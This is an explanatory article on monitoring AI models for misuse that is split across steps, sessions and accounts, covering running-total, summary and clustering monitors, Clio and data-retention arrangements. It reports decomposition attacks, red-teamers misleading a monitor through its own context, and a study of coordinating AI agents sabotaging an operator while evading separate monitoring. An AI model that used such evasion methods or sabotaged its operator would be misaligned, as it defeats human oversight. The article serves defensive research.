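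The monitors, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama Guard 3, were also older, small models that were weak by the standards of late 2026. Alfano and colleagues tested a newer monitor on 88 kinds of harmful cyber behaviour. Without monitoring, 77 of them succeeded at least once, and with it, 16 still succeeded at least once without being flagged. The monitor flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. These figures don't measure how well it would catch misuse divided among accounts, but they are a reason not to treat the 20% catch rate as typical of current monitors.

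Even the older monitor did better in another test, in which Brown and colleagues mixed the distributed attacks into harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 75% of campaigns while wrongly stopping 2.72% of harmless conversations.

The catch rate may be higher partly because of how catches were counted. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, while the false positive rate was calculated per conversation.

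With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the standard monitor caught 55% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%. Real services may have a far higher ratio of harmless traffic. The researchers took the harmless traffic from existing records of coding agents and web tasks, which may not resemble any one provider's traffic. Their stateful monitor, which compares activity across accounts, caught more campaigns than the standard monitor in both mixtures, but its advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew.

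### Whether the attackers needed the help

A monitor that misses a fragment does little harm if the attacker could easily have done the work without the model. The 2026 study offers the clearest evidence that divided help can matter. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the selected hacking tasks alone, but it solved between 36.7% and 40% of them when it directed several copies of GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Those copies never received the full task.

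Kothamasu and colleagues also tested whether a weak model without refusals could complete the tasks. A version of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed completed none of the 253. But this is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might have done much better. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model in the same study, fully completed 15.7% of the harmful tasks when given them whole. As freely available models improve, attackers will have less need to get help from a closely monitored one.

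Splitting is not always the most effective attack. In the 2025 benchmark, it worked much better than the other attacks against GPT-5, raising the share of correct answers to about 50%, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak did slightly better, with 67% compared with 66% for splitting.

### Sabotage by the model itself

In all the cases so far, a person had the harmful aim and used a model to pursue it. Researchers also study whether a model could secretly work against its operator. *Multi-Agent AI Control*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Makins, Angelini and colleagues, found that in a simulated AI company, monitoring agents separately becomes less likely to catch any attacker as more agents coordinate. In other simulations, a single agent had a hidden side task within a long piece of work. The best monitors of 2025 usually recognised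 the sabotage but still made basic mistakes.

An operator runs all the agents and can keep their records together, which gives it one advantage over a provider looking for human misuse.

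## Can a monitor join the evidence within one task?

A monitor that follows a task from start to finish can combine signs of misuse that are each too weak to justify an alarm. Suppose there is one case of misuse for every 10,000 honest tasks, and the monitor detects a step that is twice as likely in misuse as in honest work. By Bayes' rule, this step doubles the odds of misuse from 1:10,000 to 2:10,000. Each further step of the same kind doubles them again.

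| Steps seen | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2 to 10,000 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 32 to 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 10,000 | 9% |
| 14 | 16,384 to 10,000 | 62% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 10,000 | 99% |

Real tasks are rarely this one-sided. Suppose a certain kind of step makes up 40% of the steps in misuse and 20% in honest work. Each such step doubles the odds of misuse, and any other step multiplies them by 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). A typical misuse of 20 steps would contain eight that raise the odds and twelve that lower them, which together would multiply the odds by only about eight. At that rate, the monitor would need about 88 steps to reach even odds.

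A step that is equally common in misuse and honest work multiplies the odds of misuse by one, so a thousand such steps, scored separately, leave the odds unchanged. If every step of a harmful task is like this, the monitor has to examine how the steps relate to each other, just as a reviewer might notice that two suppliers share a bank account.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that once we know whether a task is honest or harmful, one step doesn't help predict the next. Suppose a bill for exactly $4,000 is twice as likely to come from a sham supplier as from an honest one, and the honest cleaning firm sends fifteen of them. A monitor that treated the bills as independent would multiply the odds by 32,768 and put the probability of fraud at 77%. But suppliers of both kinds tend to repeat the same bill,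 so the last fourteen add almost no evidence of fraud.

*E-valuator* (2025), a paper on predicting whether an agent's final answer will be correct, notes that scores for the steps of an agent's work are also generally not independent. Its test uses the sequence of scores so far and can run after every step while keeping the false alarm rate under a set limit.

A monitor that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, but a standard result in probability theory limits this risk. If the monitor's likelihoods are right, the chance that the odds of misuse ever rise by a factor of 100 or more during an honest task is at most 1%, however long the task lasts. Doubling the odds seven times is enough to pass that level. In the example, however, the probability of misuse would then still be only about 1.3%, so nearly all the alarms would be false.

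### Keeping a running total

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a running total to detect conversations in which a user gradually leads a model into giving harmful answers. At each turn, it computes a risk score from the model's internal activations. It converts the score to the logarithm of the odds, so that evidence can be added instead of multiplied, and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. It adds the result to the total and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

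The total can't fall below zero. If four turns contribute +1, −2, +1 and +1.5, the total after each turn is 1, 0, 1 and 2.5. Without this floor, a long harmless beginning would build up a negative total that later evidence of harm would first have to cancel.

Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with five guards that judge each turn alone. On their main benchmark, the guards had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 and false positive rates of 15% to 22%, and their alarms came, on average, slightly after the model had given a harmful answer. SafeDream had an AUROC of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 7.9%, and its alarms came 1.1 turns before the harmful answer. It had learned from other conversations in the same benchmark, which probably helped.

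When the running total is high but still below the threshold, the software simulates how the conversation might continue with an attacker and with an ordinary user, and raises an alarm if the two simulations differ enough. In the researchers' tests, the simulation accounts for most of the early warning, while the running total mainly reduces false alarms.

Improving the scores for single steps can also help more than adding them up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares detectors that look for the point where a model starts making things up. At the same false alarm rate, a simple detector that scored each token separately took 31 tokens to react, and one that accumulated evidence took 11 to 13, counting only the cases it caught. But a more flexible detector with no memory took 18. Accumulation accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement, though it may matter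 more for distributed harm, where single steps contain less evidence.

### Reading the whole record

A language model can also judge the steps together without keeping an explicit total. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which are inexpensive language models. Whenever a new user message or tool output arrives, the monitor rereads all of them and estimates the probability that everything so far serves a harmful purpose.

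Pramod and colleagues tested nine of these monitors' prompts on harmful tasks that users had split into smaller requests, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. Five prompts caught 93% to 95% of harmful records at a false positive rate of at most 10%. The other four, which included worked examples, gave 10% to 31% of harmless records the highest possible score, so no threshold could bring their false positive rate below 10%.

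When the monitor saw only the agent's current message, it caught 78% of the harmful records, with an AUROC of 0.90. When it saw the whole conversation so far and judged the tasks together, it caught 96%, with an AUROC of 0.96. Each of the eight other models that ran both versions also had a higher AUROC with the whole conversation. Even a model with two billion parameters reached 0.94 that way.

An AUROC of 0.90 for single messages means that many of them looked suspicious on their own. The benchmark therefore shows that joining evidence helps when the fragments contain some evidence of harm, but it doesn't test cases where each fragment looks harmless by itself.

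Rereading takes a lot of compute. If a task has 100 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything so far after each step processes about 2.5 million tokens, compared with 50,000 if it read each step once. With rereading, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Long records also dilute the evidence, as long documents do for detectors of prompt injection. When Pramod and colleagues added unrelated harmless requests to the harmful records, every monitor's catch rate fell, though only by 1 to 5 percentage points. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *TRACE*, where the longest contexts exceeded 8,000 words. The safety rate of a model fine-tuned to judge whole records fell below 50% on the longest ones. However, their models had only four to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected.

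### Keeping a running summary

A monitor can keep notes to avoid rereading the full record. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called ShadowMem that does this. Before each of the agent's actions, one part of the monitor updates short notes on anything relevant to safety. Another part, the judge, reads only the notes and the proposed action, then approves or blocks it. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, does both jobs.

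The researchers tested ShadowMem on attacks in which each tool call looks harmless but the sequence does damage. They trained some versions by rewarding correct decisions.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the full record, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Judge reads notes, neither part trained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
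| Judge reads notes, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% | 6,700 |
| Judge reads notes, both parts trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Without training, the version with notes blocked everything, which explains its perfect security. With training, it did better than the version with the full record on both measures and cost about half as much.

The test was small, though. At most 18 harmless tasks were left after training. The attack figures are all multiples of 1/24, so the difference between 16.7% and 8.3% may come from two attacks. The attacks were also short, averaging 3.4 turns, although the longest had 24.

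Relying on a summary is risky because the monitor has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. In the hot tub case, the assistant might read that the client is pregnant long before it sees the water temperature. If the summary left out the pregnancy, the booking would look safe to the monitor.

Wang and colleagues' training method rewards the monitor's note-taking part for correct decisions at later steps as well as the current one. When they rewarded only the current decision, the share of successful attacks rose from 8.3% to 12.5%. When they penalised long notes too heavily, it rose to 20.8%, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. With no length penalty, the results were as good as with the normal penalty, but the monitor used about 13% more tokens.

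Hong and colleagues found that performance with notes fell much more as the text grew. They tested an earlier version of ShadowMem, then called MAGE, and its safety rate fell from about 78% on the shortest contexts to 55% on the longest. In Wang and colleagues' own test, the share of successful attacks stayed at or below 10% regardless of the number of turns. The first test measured the effect of text length and the second the effect of the number of turns, and a few long turns can contain more text than many short ones.

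Anthropic has used summaries to monitor real traffic. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system from early 2025 that reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens. The originals can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long and include images. Staff compared a sample of summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These checks covered one interaction at a time, so they don't measure how often a summary left out something that mattered only in combination with another interaction.

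Notes can also carry hostile text from one step to the next, as the notes on the long contract did in the first section. Wang and colleagues say that their notes are only partly isolated from what the agent reads. When attackers knew how ShadowMem worked and targeted it, at most 12.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with up to 37.5% against the untrained version.

### Selecting and linking evidence

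Pramod and colleagues tested another design, a monitor called extract-and-evaluate, which makes two model calls for each of the agent's messages. In the first call, a model reads the full record so far and copies out at least five passages that bear on whether the agent is acting suspiciously. In the second, a model gives a score based only on the user's first message and these passages.

Unlike ShadowMem's notes, the quotations can change as the task goes on, so the first call can select an early detail once a later step makes it important. But the second call can't use anything the first one missed, and quotations taken out of context can mislead, as Ought found with short quotes from film reviews. On the divided tasks, selection did not improve detection overall. Its AUROC was 0.95, about the same as when the monitor read the whole conversation.

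TRACE, the monitor that Hong and colleagues designed, selects evidence but also keeps the full record. One model reads the full record and compresses the evidence into 16 vectors, which are lists of numbers instead of words. A second model then reads both the vectors and the full record and decides whether the task was harmful. It uses the vectors as a guide to the record, which still contains any detail that the compression lost.

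The model compresses the whole record at once so that it can link facts that are far apart. In one of the researchers' examples, an exaggerated claim about a product, a plan for advertising and a consumer audience appear in separate parts of the record. Notes might list these as unrelated items, whereas the model can relate them to each other.

The table shows accuracy on three tests of agent safety with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model. AgentAuditor is a guard that looks up safety guidelines while it judges.

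| Test | Fine-tuned model | AgentAuditor | Running notes (MAGE) | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | 80.2% | 80.8% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | 90.5% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| R-Judge | 92.4% | 78.6% | 92.6% | 93.4% |

TRACE was clearly better on ASSEBench. On the other two tests, it led running notes by about one percentage point. The results for notes varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, so this lead may not be real. TRACE's advantage was greatest in the test of context length, where its safety rate fell only from about 79% to 76%.

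Hong and colleagues also removed the vectors, and accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop is weaker evidence for the design than its size suggests, because the second model is frozen apart from a final scoring layer, so removing the vectors also removes nearly everything the system learned. In a better test of whether the vectors hold useful evidence, they replaced the trained queries that produce the vectors with random ones, and accuracy on ASSEBench fell from 91.6% to 70.8%.

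TRACE is hard to audit because people can't read its vectors. A reviewer who receives an alarm from ShadowMem can read the notes and the judge's reasons, and extract-and-evaluate supplies the passages themselves. With TRACE, the reviewer would have to search the full record for the evidence.

### Raising the alarm in time

A monitor may identify a harmful task correctly but too late to prevent the harm. Suppose an employee uses an agent to pay a sham supplier. At message 12, the agent agrees to write a delivery note for goods that never arrived. It agrees to make the payment at message 30 and makes it at message 31. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as timely if it comes between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the action that achieves the harmful goal, which here means between messages 12 and 31. In their benchmark, the median length of this period was ten messages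 for divided tasks and two for prompt injections.

The researchers call it the harm window, and they count only a monitor's first alarm. The table shows when monitors first raised an alarm on divided tasks. The researchers set each threshold using separate harmless records, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%.

| What the monitor judged | False positive rate | Too early | In time | Too late | No alarm |
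|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations | 8.0% | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| The agent's current message alone | 8.6% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 13.0% | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| The purpose of the conversation so far | 8.0% | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| The same, with Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt | 10.3% | 90.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

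Late alarms were rare, and most alarms came before the agent had committed to anything harmful. Choosing the threshold in hindsight for the best timing, with at most 10% false positives, raised the share of timely alarms to 50% for monitors using selected quotations and 43% for those using the latest action in context. These two kinds of monitor raised timely alarms on 90% and 95% of prompt injections, because the agent had usually done nothing suspicious before it obeyed the injected instruction.

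Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms and found that only one was plainly wrong. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as drafting a misleading document, which their definition of harm deliberately excludes, and two concerned steps that were already harmful. Some alarms also came one message early because the monitor flagged the user's request rather than the agent's response. The start of the window is uncertain too. Language models chose it, and when a second model labelled 40 of the records, it chose the same message in 67.5% of cases.

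Early alarms have a drawback, because the agent might still refuse. The researchers copied the harmful records and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, because of what came before the refusal. Monitors that judged the purpose of the conversation usually rated the refusal itself as highly suspicious, with average scores of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on nearly all models. A user could therefore face a block or a human review even after the agent had refused the request.

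A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for most services. With one misuse for every 10,000 honest tasks, a monitor that caught 95% of misuse would raise more than a thousand false alarms for each misuse it caught. Pramod and colleagues report that with false positives limited to 2%, most of their main monitors had no usable threshold with Gemma, because too many harmless records received the highest scores. A monitor with this many false alarms could select records for closer review, but it shouldn't stop tasks by itself.

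Whether an alarm prevents harm also depends on when the monitor runs. ShadowMem checks each action before the agent carries it out, and on average its first alarm came almost exactly at the turn when the agent proposed the harmful action. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies' monitors of their internal agents review actions only after the agents have carried them out. TRACE compresses a complete record, so it would also find the sham payment only after the agent had made it. Hong and colleagues leave a version that works during the task to future research.

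## Can a monitor join the evidence across sessions and accounts?

ShadowMem and TRACE start with the record of a single task, so the related pieces are already together. If someone divides the work among several sessions or accounts, a monitor first has to find those pieces among other users' traffic. Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor that does this as requests arrive. In simulations, it caught divided attacks earlier than a standard monitor did. However, it has to store what many users wrote, and its assessment of some requests depends partly on what other people have asked.

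### From single requests to clusters

The monitor takes each new request, together with the conversation so far, through five steps:

1. A language model reads it alone and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
3. The software compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster, or group of similar conversations. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
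4. The software stores suspicious text and its score with the cluster, drops duplicates, and sorts the entries by score.
5. If the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or if evidence from other sessions in the cluster has passed a threshold, a second language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose a standard monitor refuses any request that scores 0.8 or more. Three requests from different accounts score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35, so it would allow them all. The stateful monitor adds up the highest scores in the cluster. If the threshold for the top three scores is 1.2, their total of 1.25 exceeds it, and the next request to join the cluster goes to the second model.

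That model's instructions tell it to give more weight to a pattern that recurs in several sessions than to repetition within one. They also tell it not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities.

A cluster's total grows only if the fragments leave some trace, so Brown and colleagues say the monitor helps when the fragments leave enough related evidence to cluster.

Clusters also reduce the amount of computation. The larger simulation had 27,200 harmless conversations, which make about 370 million pairs, so regrouping them all whenever a request arrived would be far too slow. Comparing only the new request with every stored conversation would still take 27,200 comparisons. If the conversations formed 500 clusters, comparing the request with their centres would take only 500 comparisons, plus the work of sorting the results. This reduction depends on having far fewer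 clusters than conversations, so the software merges clusters that keep matching the same requests.

The second model uses more compute per request, but few requests reach it. The delay was close to that of a standard monitor for about 99% of requests and longer for the rest.

### What it caught in simulations

The simulations with mixed traffic covered 50 distributed attacks, and Brown and colleagues repeated them with five different samples of harmless conversations. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, and a campaign counted as caught after a single refusal.

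| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught about five more campaigns out of 50 at the same false positive rate. The researchers report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but at these settings it was similar in both streams.

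Joining the evidence also reduced false alarms. To catch 85% of campaigns in the larger stream, the standard monitor would have wrongly refused a request in about 2,450 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. The stateful monitor did so in about 1,170.

At that setting, the stateful monitor also refused sooner. At the 99th percentile, an attacker completed about 25 harmful steps before a refusal with the stateful monitor, compared with 37 with a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. A missed campaign is counted at its full length, so this measure improves when a monitor misses fewer campaigns as well as when it reacts sooner.

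Even the lowest false positive rate in these tests, 1.47%, would be a problem for a large service. A provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of them. The rate could be higher among people who work in computer security, because their honest requests are the most likely to resemble an attacker's and the simulated traffic probably included few such requests.

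### The overseer reads hostile text again

The first step preserves context isolation because the model scores each request separately. Hostile text can lower the score of its own request but not the scores of other requests, and ordinary arithmetic determines when a cluster needs review. The second model lacks this isolation because it reads text from several accounts in one prompt, and any text an attacker wrote may include instructions meant for the monitor.

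Brown and colleagues tested this by having six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The attackers knew how it worked and could see its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, and in 644 of those sessions they tried to mislead the second model through its own context. The monitor caught 528 of these, or 82%. The other 116 escaped detection, though the attackers may not have completed a harmful task in every one.

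The exercise also exposed two weaknesses in the clustering. Related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. The final version therefore checks several related clusters and passes only the most suspicious entries to the second model.

To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try variants of it in several sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose until about 8,000 tokens and then levelled off.

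The second model is told to treat all the evidence as untrusted and never to follow instructions in it. Such a warning is weak protection on its own, since a similar one stopped only about half of the attacks on Nikolić and colleagues' web agents.

Some published isolation measures could protect a pooled monitor better than others. A vote like RobustRAG's would be a poor fit because it would ignore how entries relate to each other, and because the attacker may have written most of the entries in a cluster that formed around a campaign.

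Restricted answers, as in masking for web agents, look more promising. A quarantined model could read each conversation separately and answer fixed questions about it, and the second model would see only the answers. Text in a hostile conversation could still cause false answers about that conversation, but it could not instruct the second model. However, the operator would have to choose the questions in advance, and the second model would miss any link they didn't cover. Hu and Wang's monitors failed in a similar way when they had all the text but no description of the form to look for.

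Brown and colleagues' design already has another protection, because the second model can only return a score and a decision to allow or refuse. Someone who misleads it can get a harmful request through or have a harmless one refused, but can't make it send an email or run a command.

An attempt to mislead the monitor can also be useful evidence, because honest users rarely have a reason to address the monitor. But if an honest user's agent opens a web page that contains instructions for the monitor, those instructions become part of the conversation without the user's knowledge, and the monitor might flag the user.

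### Retrieving requests with the same purpose

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that searches past requests directly instead of grouping them into clusters. When a new request arrives, the monitor retrieves the few past requests closest to it. A language model then reads them together, infers what task they might serve, and decides whether that task is harmful.

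The parts of a task may look unrelated. In one example from Liao and colleagues, someone planning a robotics project asks separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary embedding model places texts mainly by subject, so it would probably put the battery question near other people's questions about batteries. The researchers therefore trained a small embedding model on pairs of requests from the same task, to place such requests close together even when their subjects differ.

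They tested it on requests that another model had reworded. On average, the ten closest matches included 64.9% of the other parts of the same task. The best general embedding model, which was more than 25 times as large, found 58.8%.

The next table shows how many harmful tasks four language models recognised from the retrieved requests. For the last column, the researchers skipped the search and gave the models five other requests known to belong to the same task.

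| Model that judged the requests | One retrieved request | Five retrieved requests | Five requests from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

Retrieving five requests instead of one raised the catch rate by 18 to 27 percentage points. Perfect retrieval would have added only 1 to 4 more points, so most of the remaining errors came from the models that judged the evidence. The largest of these models did worst because it flagged too few harmful tasks.

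With five retrieved requests, 86% to 95% of the tasks the models flagged were harmful. This share, called precision, depends heavily on how common harmful tasks are. If half of the test tasks were harmful, the figures for Qwen3-8B would imply a false positive rate of about 7%. At that rate, with one harmful task for every 10,000 harmless ones, the same monitor would raise roughly 950 false alarms for each harmful task it caught.

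The test also let each request match any other part of its task, including later parts. In live traffic, the first request of a task has no earlier part to match, so a monitor would have less evidence at the start, when stopping the task would do the most good.

Liao and colleagues then added 50,000 real user requests to test whether volume would hide the evidence. It mostly didn't, as the closest match still came from the same task for 95.7% of the 2,005 test requests. But the figure fell to 77.2% when, for each test request, they added five requests on similar subjects from other tasks.

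Matching accuracy fell most for harmful tasks. With these similar requests and 24 competing tasks in the bank, the five embedding models found a correct closest match for 51% to 62% of harmful requests, compared with 88% to 96% of benign ones. A service with many users who work on similar problems is therefore harder to monitor than its size alone suggests. Liao and colleagues propose the method for selecting cases to review and don't consider it a complete defence.

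Both monitors have to infer from the traffic which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proved that when a service can't link accounts, no monitor that relies on requests alone can both reliably stop misuse split across them and rarely block honest users. The service therefore needs other evidence, such as reliable proof of identity.

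### Suspicion by association

Suppose a security engineer asks an assistant to find out which of the company's servers run outdated software. The request scores 0.4, which would normally be low enough to pass. But several attackers have recently made similar requests, so the engineer's request is grouped with theirs and the whole cluster goes to the second model. The engineer may then get a refusal because of the attackers' conversations.

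The engineer would find it hard to contest that refusal, because the evidence is in other people's conversations and the provider can't show it without exposing them. According to the instructions for the second model in Brown and colleagues' monitor, its policy is deliberately strict and may block legitimate defensive work. Liao and colleagues warn of a related error, in which a monitor combines unrelated past requests and infers a harmful purpose that nobody had.

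The harm from such errors depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If a request is refused, the engineer can probably do the work another way, but a banned account could stop a whole company's work. Anthropic has used clusters to find accounts that break its rules, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) states that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban or restrict accounts on that basis alone.

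### What Clio hides and what it reveals

Clio is Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. A model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts normally see only the groups. Clio processes past conversations in batches, so unlike Brown and colleagues' monitor, it can't stop a request as it arrives. But it is cheap, at $48.81 for an example run of 100,000 conversations.

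Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model leaves private information out of each conversation's summary.
- The software discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
- The model leaves private information out of each group's description.
- Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups that remained at the end. In a separate test, Clio assigned 94% of about 19,500 artificial conversations to the right broad category. The researchers don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free-text descriptions.

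Discarding small groups of conversations protects privacy, but it can also discard the evidence of a campaign. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, describes this filter as an added privacy measure and gives the example of dropping groups with fewer than 50 conversations. At that setting, the filter would remove a fraud carried out in fifteen conversations unless the software had grouped them with many similar harmless ones.

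For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off two of the four layers, the size limits and the final privacy check. It can also trace the results to individual accounts. Privacy then depends much more on access rules, which let only a small number of authorised staff see the results.

This version has found harm that single conversations didn't show. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but authorised staff looked into the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it.

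Clio can also help honest users. Tamkin and colleagues compared its groups with the alarms from Anthropic's other classifiers and found that the classifiers often flagged some kinds of harmless conversation, including advice on job applications, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. A reviewer who saw only one of these false alarms might not have noticed the pattern.

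But Clio detects patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. It can't establish what a user intends, and there may be misuse even when it finds no suspicious group.

### Who keeps the records

A monitor can't compare conversations that the provider has already deleted. Many business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or outputs. Since June 9, 2026, it has kept both for 30 days by default for its most capable models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples. In November, Anthropic extended the policy to its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its *Covered Models*.

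By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. If a chat or session is flagged as breaking its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the content for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, so a false alarm can affect privacy for longer.

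A 30-day record is long enough to connect sessions from the same week but too short to cover a slow campaign. If the sham supplier sent its fifteen invoices over five months, the record would contain only about three of them. Keeping records longer would expose more private data, and old ambiguous entries could cause more false alarms, as they did in the red-teaming exercise.

Many regulated companies can't let a provider hold their data even for 30 days, so Anthropic and OpenAI have designed systems that leave the records with the customer. The table compares these systems with Anthropic's standard policy.

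| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can review flagged content | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard policy | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this option | The customer's own staff, with automated review turned on | The customer |
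| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, with zero data retention | On infrastructure that the customer controls | The customer's own staff | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials. Anthropic planned to phase the system in from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers to their traffic but has no stored conversations to compare later.

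Under OpenAI's system, staff can't read a customer's content even after an alarm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant records. This protects privacy, but OpenAI can't clear up a false alarm by reading the conversation unless the customer provides it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs.

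The system's stored records also limit what it can find. OpenAI began introducing the system on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide to the terms by the consultancy Convective. The guide says the system saves an encrypted record of an interaction for 30 days if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. If every fragment of a harmful task looks harmless to the classifier, only sampling can preserve the evidence. At a sampling rate of one in ten, for example, the records of a 15-part campaign would contain an average of 1.5 parts.

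Sending alerts to the customer works well when someone has stolen an employee's credentials, since the customer also wants to stop the misuse. It works less well if the people who receive the alerts are responsible for the misuse, though OpenAI would still learn the category and severity and could take action. A campaign that uses accounts at several customers is harder to detect, because the evidence would be in separate stores that different customers control. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its system can compare records across customers.
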